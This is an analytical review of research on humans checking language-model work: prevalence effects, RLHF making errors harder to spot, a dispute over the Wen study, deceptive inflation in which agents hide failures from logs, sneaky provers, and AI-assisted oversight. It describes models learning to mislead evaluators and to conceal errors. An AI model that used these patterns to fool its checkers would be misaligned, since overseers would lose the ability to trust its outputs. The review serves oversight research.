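People who search images for a target, such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in luggage, miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading breast-screening scans found cancers when half of the cases contained one but missed the same cancers when only 1% did. The effect also occurs in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

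People who expect a target to be rare tend to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report one. Needing stronger evidence can be sensible. If a checker with a sensitivity (d') of 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones equally, the best threshold is c = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d', where p is the base rate, the share of solutions that are correct.

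| Base rate | Best threshold (c) | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 75% | +0.5 | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | +1.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 99% | +2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

As the model improves, this checker accepts a growing share of the model's errors, even though the checker is no less able to recognise them. Accepting more of them would be a poor policy wherever missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

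The prevalence effect might occur when people check language models' solutions, but no known experiment has tested this by giving people the same solutions in batches with different shares of errors. Reading a proof also differs from scanning an image, because the reader has to follow an argument and may be able to test the result. *The message matters* studies a closer case, in which people search for rare cancers with software that marks suspicious areas, but that software helps them find the target and does not produce the work under review.

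Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier experiment in which people became more willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets were rare. A checker who behaved this way would start to object to minor oddities as real errors became rarer. Lyu and colleagues found that feedback influences which effect occurs. People who use language models often never learn whether the answers they accepted were right, so it is hard to say which effect to expect.

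If the usual prevalence effect carries over, adding checkers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which is about people classifying blood cell images, warns that annotators who all see the same low share of targets may make the same mistakes.

### Why some checkers reject correct solutions

Whether people err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones depends partly on how they reach a verdict. The table gives the error rates that five simple rules would produce under three assumptions: research exposes 20% of errors, checkers who solve the problem themselves are right 80% of the time, and cautious checkers can confirm 60% of right solutions and never confirm a wrong one.

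| Rule | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the model's answer | 100% | 0% |
| Accept unless research exposes an error | 80% | 0% |
| Solve the problem and compare answers (two options) | 20% | 20% |
| Solve the problem and compare answers (five options) | 5% | 20% |
| Reject unless the solution can be confirmed | 0% | 40% |

When people check a model's answer to a multiple-choice problem by comparing it with their own, the number of options affects which mistakes they make. A checker whose own answer is wrong will always reject a correct model answer. If the model is also wrong, the two answers always match when there are only two options, so the checker accepts. With five options, they match only a quarter of the time if mistakes are spread evenly, so false rejections become four times as common as false acceptances.

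This could explain much of the contrast between the two main studies. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants could not solve, so participants could only look for contradictions or defer to the model. Deutsch and Oca used basic multiple-choice physics questions that many of their students could solve. The students made more false rejections than false acceptances, as would be expected if most of them compared the model's answer with their own. But the researchers did not record the students' answers, so this explanation is untested.

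Being told to look for errors may also lead people to reject more right solutions. The closest test is Puppart and Aru's small experiment, in which a short lesson on ChatGPT made students reject more of the right solutions. The lesson covered several topics, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of a warning alone. Deutsch and Oca's opening question about hallucinations may have had a similar effect, but no comparison group skipped it. But suspicion does not always change people's verdicts. Most of the clinicians who learned that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of their medical questions kept agreeing with it as often as before.

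A high share of planted errors could have a similar effect, since participants who keep finding errors come to expect them. Research on visual search offers some support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to counter the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, by adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. No known experiment has tested this with language-model solutions. If it happens there too, studies in which half or more of the solutions are wrong will overstate how often people reject correct answers in everyday use and understate how often they accept wrong ones.

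People may also reject a valid method because they haven't seen it before. Students often learn to calculate how high a thrown ball rises from its speed and the time it takes to stop. A model might instead set the ball's initial kinetic energy equal to the potential energy it has gained at the top, ½mv² = mgh, which gives h = v²/2g in one line. A student who knows only the first method might think the solution had skipped a step, or that the answer should depend on the ball's mass. This may be one reason why none of Suárez and González's trainee teachers accepted a correct AI solution outright. But they all saw a similar kind of solution, so the study can't show whether a more familiar method would have changed their minds. A proper test would give people two correct solutions to the same problem, one using a familiar method and one using an unfamiliar method, but no known study has done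 this.

Finally, some problems mislead the people checking the solutions. Most programmers rejected the correct assertion for the function "match_parens", for example, and some physics students objected to an AI solution because of their own misconceptions. Researchers have not shown that the checkers' own mistakes caused the false rejections. They could test this by asking people to solve each problem before showing them a correct solution. If such mistakes are the cause, most of the false rejections should come from people who got the problem wrong.

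## Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Developers train language models on people's verdicts, so the errors that checkers miss can affect later models' answers. If wrong answers that look right earn the same reward as right ones, training should remove obvious errors and leave hidden ones. Checkers would then accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see, even if they were as skilled and careful as before. One experiment with human checkers found this pattern, but other researchers dispute whether ordinary training would produce it.

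### How selection favours hidden errors

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, a quarter contain an obvious error and a quarter a hidden one. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and of those with hidden errors, but 10% of those with obvious errors. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate.

| | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Approved | False acceptance rate |
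|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70% | 50% |
| After one round | 64% | 4% | 32% | 87% | 82% |
| After two rounds | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 90% | 89% |

The model improves with training, and its approval rate rises steadily. But the false acceptance rate also climbs, from 50% to 89%. Raters still treat each kind of answer exactly as they did at the start, but hidden errors now make up a larger share of the errors that remain. There is still one hidden error for every two correct answers, because raters approve both equally often and training therefore favors neither.

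In practice, a reward model that imitates the raters scores most of the answers, so the raters' blind spots affect training only if the reward model learns them. Random rating mistakes largely average out, but the model being trained can learn to exploit systematic ones. It can also earn approval by giving the right answer, but if it can't work that out, it can gain approval only by becoming more convincing.

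An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), reported that five leading AI assistants consistently showed a related effect, sycophancy, which is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. The paper suggested that RLHF may encourage it.

### Verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared how people judged models' outputs from before and after RLHF. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming problems. For each reading question, the model chose one of two options and argued for it.

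Wen's team ran the training three times, each with a different reward. For reading questions, one run used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and another used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Checkers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the official suite. This reward's correlation with checkers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between checkers and higher than the full test suite's 0.49.

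Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, checked answers to the reading questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. Wen's team had dropped other candidates during a practice phase, including some who blindly agreed with the model. The checkers did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
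|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that checkers approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Outputs that were correct | little change | little change | little change |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, checkers were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

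The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increases can't be explained by the trained model failing on different questions. On a reading question with two options, both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, so only their arguments differed. Each comparison includes about 100 of these shared errors. With one verdict per question, the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points, which is smaller than each of the three increases.

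The other figures allow a rough estimate of the change in false rejections. The share of outputs that checkers approve equals the share that are correct, plus those wrongly accepted, minus those wrongly rejected. If correctness did not change, wrongly accepted programs rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of all programs, and wrongly rejected ones stayed level. In the reading run with the general reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5. Checkers therefore seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If they had only become more willing to approve outputs, they would have rejected noticeably fewer correct ones.

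The checkers tried at least as hard on the trained model's work as on the original's. On programs, they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds of the ten minutes allowed, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. Error rates on reading questions rose for 71% of checkers with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. On programs, they rose for 90%.

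Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so checkers relied more on testing, and the incorrect programs often passed the tests they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the checker tried. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but was easier to reject, because its simple structure made the error easy to find.

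As a control, Wen's team also trained the models with actual correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The models gave more correct answers, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors harder to spot.

### The dispute over the cause

Wen and colleagues say they used a standard RLHF method and did nothing to encourage misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

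The main problem Chandna's team found was that the reward model for the reading questions was not given the passage. It received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could assess how an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained also received too little text, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The team had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to settle the question. In most cases, then, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, which left persuasion as the main way to get a higher reward. When the team reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

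The programming run had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code.

Chandna's team then repeated one of the three runs, the reading task with the general reward, under different conditions:

| Conditions | What happened to the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original code | fell slightly while the reward rose |
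| Full passages, newer model, revised instructions | rose from 49% to 72% |
| Shortened passages, newer model, revised instructions | stayed close to guessing |

The newer model was Llama 3.1, and under the revised instructions it had to reason before answering. With the full passages, the model learned to answer correctly during training, the opposite of the original result.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. Their third set of conditions does not support this, because the text was missing there too and accuracy did not fall. The older model or the original instructions must have contributed. More importantly, nobody asked people to judge the outputs of the new runs. The rise in accuracy to 72% doesn't show that false acceptance would have stayed level, because a model can become more accurate while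 its remaining errors become harder to spot, as in the example with obvious and hidden errors.

In a reply posted with the December 2025 version on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They added that training software often shortens inputs, that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that they had never rewarded or requested deception. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

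The reply supports the experiment as a reasonable test of what happens when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and not on the evidence, but it is less convincing as a defence of the claim that the method was standard. A human rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation in the passage, while the reward model could not. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text does not discuss the omission.

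Chandna's team agrees with Wen's that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and says that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' ratings, and they think the effect it found is probably inflated.

The finding about human checking stands despite the critique. The checkers had the full passage or could run the program, and they still accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models, however those outputs came to be so convincing. The critique does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF leads to such outputs, especially in the reading task. The doubt is weaker for programming, where the reward resembled the checkers' own tests, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna's team did not repeat the run.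 If Wen's team kept the same length limits when it trained on true correctness, those limits alone can't explain the difference. Even so, two simple tests are only a stand-in for human approval, and both tasks used small models far weaker than current ones.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while evaluators watched from a single angle. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had succeeded. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this kind of problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, an evaluator sees only part of what an AI agent does, forms a belief about the rest and rates the agent accordingly. With unlimited ratings, RLHF finds the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best behaviour.

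In one of their examples, an agent installs software and an evaluator reads only the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5.

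Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points), so the evaluator rates the result at the average, −2.

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
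| Try, and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try, and hide any failure | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best behaviour is to try the installation and log any failures, but training selects behaviour that hides them. This happens because a silent log earns −2 and a visible failure earns −4, even though the evaluator is already quite suspicious of silent logs.

Training would no longer reward hiding here if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. But suspicion can also make the agent waste effort showing that it has hidden nothing. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the driver, for a true value of 1, but the evaluator would probably take this for a hidden failure, which gives it an apparent value of −4.4. Trying the installation and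 logging the likely failure earns −2.5, so training selects that instead.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Training selects the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, and they prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever that behaviour looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse. For any behaviour, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the selected behaviour than for the truly best one, so the evaluator must overestimate the selected behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both.

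If a correct solution is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the checker gives a definite verdict, the average overestimate is the share of all solutions that the checker wrongly accepts, and the average underestimate is the share wrongly rejected. This also holds for a checker who sees everything but misunderstands some of it, because the calculation uses only the gap between apparent and true value. In the experiment by Wen's team, wrong acceptances rose and wrong rejections did not consistently fall, which resembles deceptive inflation.

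But the theorem compares two ideal end points, the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator and the behaviour that is best. It does not compare a model before and after training, so it doesn't imply that false acceptances rise with every round of training, or indicate how large the errors will be. It also assumes that the evaluator keeps interpreting the evidence the same way. A real evaluator who discovered hidden failures would probably start to interpret logs that show no errors differently.

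In principle, developers could correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang's team simulated four cases in which the learning algorithm was given exactly what the evaluator would believe on reading each log. This led to the best behaviour in three cases where standard RLHF had failed, but it did not help in the case shown in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so developers can't tell from the ratings which the evaluator would prefer. Developers also wouldn't know an evaluator's beliefs this precisely in practice.

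### Training for solutions that are easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train models to write solutions that people can check more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

In one experiment, a model trained only to reach the correct final answer solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Errors can therefore become harder to spot even when training does not reward approval. In the control experiment by Wen's team, however, training on true correctness left people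 who checked programs better calibrated. This may be because the program itself must pass the tests, whereas a reward for the final number does not depend on the explanation that leads to it.

Their alternative uses two models, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores how likely each one is to be correct. Training alternates between them:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
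2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions show which errors the verifier misses, and the next round trains it to catch them. The helpful prover's solutions must then pass a verifier that misses fewer errors. Without the sneaky role, the method would be close to ordinary training on approval.

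Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The human results call for some caution because Kirchner's team reports the contractors' overall accuracy, not how often they accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones. If solutions from later rounds were more often correct, contractors who tended to accept solutions would have become more accurate without getting better at spotting errors. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve with more time, so the contractors' difficulty came partly from the 45-second limit.

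The sneaky solutions had the opposite effect. Contractors judged a smaller share of them correctly from round to round, though the share stayed fairly high. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from one subtle flaw, such as a mistake in turning the words of the problem into an equation. The accuracy figures come from a pilot study that Kirchner's team considers potentially flawed. If they hold up, solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool people in a hurry. Such solutions could help train AI systems that look for errors.

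Another of their experiments is closer to RLHF. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, regardless of whether the solution was correct. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and then they retrained the verifier on the results. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds. This result also comes from a flawed pilot study, and the repeated retraining of the verifier makes the experiment different from the one by Wen's team, so it is weak evidence about whether that team's result would recur.

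The method also depends on the size gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier was about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train them. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner's team did not tune every setting, so other choices might have worked better.

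A more basic limit is that the training needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct, but people most need checkable solutions when the answer is unknown. Kirchner's team hoped that a model trained on many kinds of solved problems would also write clearly about unsolved ones, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this. They also suggested letting the first model reason in any form and training a second one to turn its work into a proof that people can follow. That might avoid the legibility tax, since the first model would only have to solve the problem.

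## Does AI assistance help people catch errors?

Developers can give the checker an AI assistant that points out faults, answers questions, gathers evidence or proposes a verdict. In early experiments, people with such help noticed more faults and answered more questions correctly. Later researchers separated the cases by whether the AI was right. They found that assisted people usually did better when it was right, but with several kinds of assistance they did worse when it was wrong, and those cases contain the errors that a checker is supposed to catch.

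### AI critiques and invented faults

Confirming a fault is often easier than finding it, so a reviewer who overlooks one wrong line in a long program may still recognise the mistake when someone points to it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea at OpenAI with summaries, not technical solutions. They asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary, and showed some labellers eight critiques written by a language model. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

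The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labellers. But assisted labellers made more criticisms. The reported figures imply that valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.2 to 0.4. Because the labellers were asked to find faults, the experiment can't show whether the extra invalid criticisms would have led them to reject good summaries.

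In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's programs. In one example, CriticGPT identified a flaw in a program that was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir". The program checked only whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2".

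In the main test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the programs, typically for about 50 minutes each. Although they could run the code, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. In a related test, with bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors who edited CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

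CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these problems, but their critiques still contained more of them than those of unassisted contractors. Longer critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese's team could adjust this balance by changing the bonus that candidate critiques received for each passage they criticised. A larger bonus has much the same effect as lowering a checker's threshold for reporting a bug.

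Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct, and a critic reports a serious bug in 18 of the 20 faulty programs and in 24 of the 80 correct ones. A reviewer who believes every report catches 90% of the faulty programs but rejects 30% of the correct ones. To avoid those 24 false rejections, the reviewer has to recognise which bugs the critic invented. McAleese and colleagues could not measure how often reviewers recognise invented bugs in correct programs, because every program in these tests had a known bug.

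They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT made up.

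### Questioning the model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried a simpler form of help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They let people question an unreliable model in a chat before answering multiple-choice questions. Their design, known as sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts, so researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether the participants got reliable information from the model. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit.

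| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants scored much higher with the model's help than they or the model did alone. But the experiment had only four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman's team excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring far above the others without help (84% and 89%), which would have undermined the design. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which gave them a chance to learn when to trust the model. People who oversee a model on unsolved problems don't get this feedback.

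On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, even more than accuracy did. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in these conversations, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all. Careful questioning would not explain this pattern, which also appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. Recchia's team suggests that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

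This strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose participants know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead adopt the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75%. This matches the observed result without anyone detecting an error by the model. The close match is partly luck, since the model is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard, and a better prompt would raise its score.

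By the same calculation, the advantage would shrink as the model becomes more accurate. Participants who follow this strategy correct the model only on questions whose answers they already know, so their accuracy exceeds the model's by 43% of its error rate. That is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

The transcripts can't prove that participants deferred to the model, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. Deference also doesn't fit the results on the reading questions, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Few participants could know those answers without reading the story, and many checked the model's answers by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the text.

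Recchia's team tested the approach on harder material in the preliminary experiment mentioned earlier, in which people questioned GPT-3.5 before choosing an answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly below the model. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the chat-only group.

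Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments helped when the model's answer was wrong, though they had not planned this analysis. Participants who read the arguments were also less swayed by the model in general. The odds they gave its answer typically grew about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. Relying less on the model helps when its answer is wrong but can hurt when it is right, which may be why the overall gain was so small.

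### Fewer corrections where the model is wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of assisted and unassisted people. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Each item received three ratings without help and three with each of two kinds of assistance. The items included factual questions, logic puzzles, plans for household robots and conversations in which an AI might have been deceptive. Raters answered each question themselves, and the researchers took the most common answer in each set of three as the group's verdict.

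In one kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without showing the model's confidence, to discourage raters from just adopting the answer it was most confident in. In the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

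Shi's team compared the raters' verdicts with answers that the same models had given separately. The quantity q₀ is the share of items that people get right among those the model gets wrong, and q₁ is the share they get right among those the model gets right. If the model's accuracy is a, then

people's overall accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

The table gives both quantities. The q₁ values follow from the paper's other figures.

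| | Model wrong (q₀) | Model right (q₁) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared with Sonnet, which was right on 65.3%* | | | |
| Unassisted | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With three possible answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| *Compared with Gemini, which was right on 63.4%* | | | |
| Unassisted | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With smaller questions | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Assistance barely changed overall accuracy, but raters who had it corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's three answers, raters did better on the items Sonnet got right, which raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, but worse on the others, which lowered it by nearly 6.

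The quantity 1 − q₀ resembles a false acceptance rate. On a yes/no item, a rater who is wrong when the model is wrong has given the model's answer, but on an item with more options the rater may have made a different mistake. The robot plans allow a more direct comparison, because raters had to accept or refuse each one. Among the detailed plans, unassisted raters accepted 10.3% of the unsafe ones. Raters accepted 18.8% when the assistance gave them three possible answers and 15.1% when it gave them smaller questions. Assisted raters were also more accurate on safe plans, so part of the increase came from a greater willingness to accept plans.

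One item concerned a trading program that had bought shares after getting tips from an insider. In its report to its manager, the program mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The reference verdict was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet gave reasons for both answers, and all three assisted raters called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have followed the model despite doubts.

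Offering alternative answers rarely helped raters avoid the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on items that asked which of two replies a user had preferred. People had little to contribute on the smaller questions, since Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers on questions about different cultures.

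The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when people should be treated differently. Sonnet's answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on 300 factual questions, perhaps because the assistant could not search the web. Without those 300 questions, raters with Sonnet's answers would have been about one point more accurate than unassisted raters. But the factual questions can account for only about 4 of the 16 points by which q₀ fell, because Sonnet had web access when it answered them on its own and got most of them right.

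Shi and colleagues warn against treating these differences as effects of the assistance. They ran each condition as a separate study, and there is no record that they assigned raters to conditions at random. The groups may have contained different kinds of people, and on some datasets they were small, with only 11 unassisted raters for the robot plans. The two kinds of assistance also used different models, so a difference between them could come from the method or the model.

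Data problems can easily distort such comparisons, and Shi's team corrected two of them before calculating the final results. For the factual questions, older ratings had given the unassisted group about seven votes per item instead of three, which made its majority verdicts look better. For the cultural questions, the scoring software had discarded 26% of unassisted responses because of their format but almost none of those given with smaller questions. Establishing the size of the effect would still require a randomised experiment.

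### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined which parts of an assistant's output help people and which mislead them. Participants judged whether a sentence from a Gemini response was accurate. The assistant broke the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 attempts that reached that verdict.

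The researchers split online raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without seeing the assistant's output, and the others saw different parts of it. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often individual raters were correct.

| What raters saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
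|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything, including reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly below 61.5% |
| Everything except confidence | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The full output helped most when the assistant was right but hurt most when it was wrong, so it produced no significant overall gain. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. This was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, which rose to 73.3% across all 280 sentences. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor hurt.

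When an assistant supplies a quotation instead of a verdict, raters have to compare it with the sentence themselves rather than adopt the assistant's judgment. The quotation may also be sound even when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Bowman's participants used the model in a similar way on the reading questions. In Recchia's main experiment, by contrast, people did their own research after seeing the model's answer.

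The advantage did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output now lowered overall accuracy. Assistance that helps a beginner may therefore be useless or harmful to the same person a few weeks later. The experiments covered only factual claims that people could look up. There may be no quotation that exposes the error in a flawed proof or physics derivation, although a failing test could do so for a program.

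### Debates with a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that the true answer is easier to defend. Jain's team tested a one-round version, showing raters two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters did no better than those without help, whether the assistant's usual verdict was right or wrong, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. The model had not been trained to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much to read as in the next-longest version, so some may have ignored the text.

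The two-sided arguments in Recchia's preliminary experiment were also a one-round debate, followed by a free conversation. They brought no clear overall gain. The two-sided arguments that Palod's team tested did no better than the model's full reasoning. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a story the judge hasn't read.

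Some results that favour debate depend on what researchers compare it with. The usual alternative is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In ordinary use, a model argues for its own answer. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes the model scores 75%. Judges who score 70% with debate would do much better than the first judge but worse than the second.

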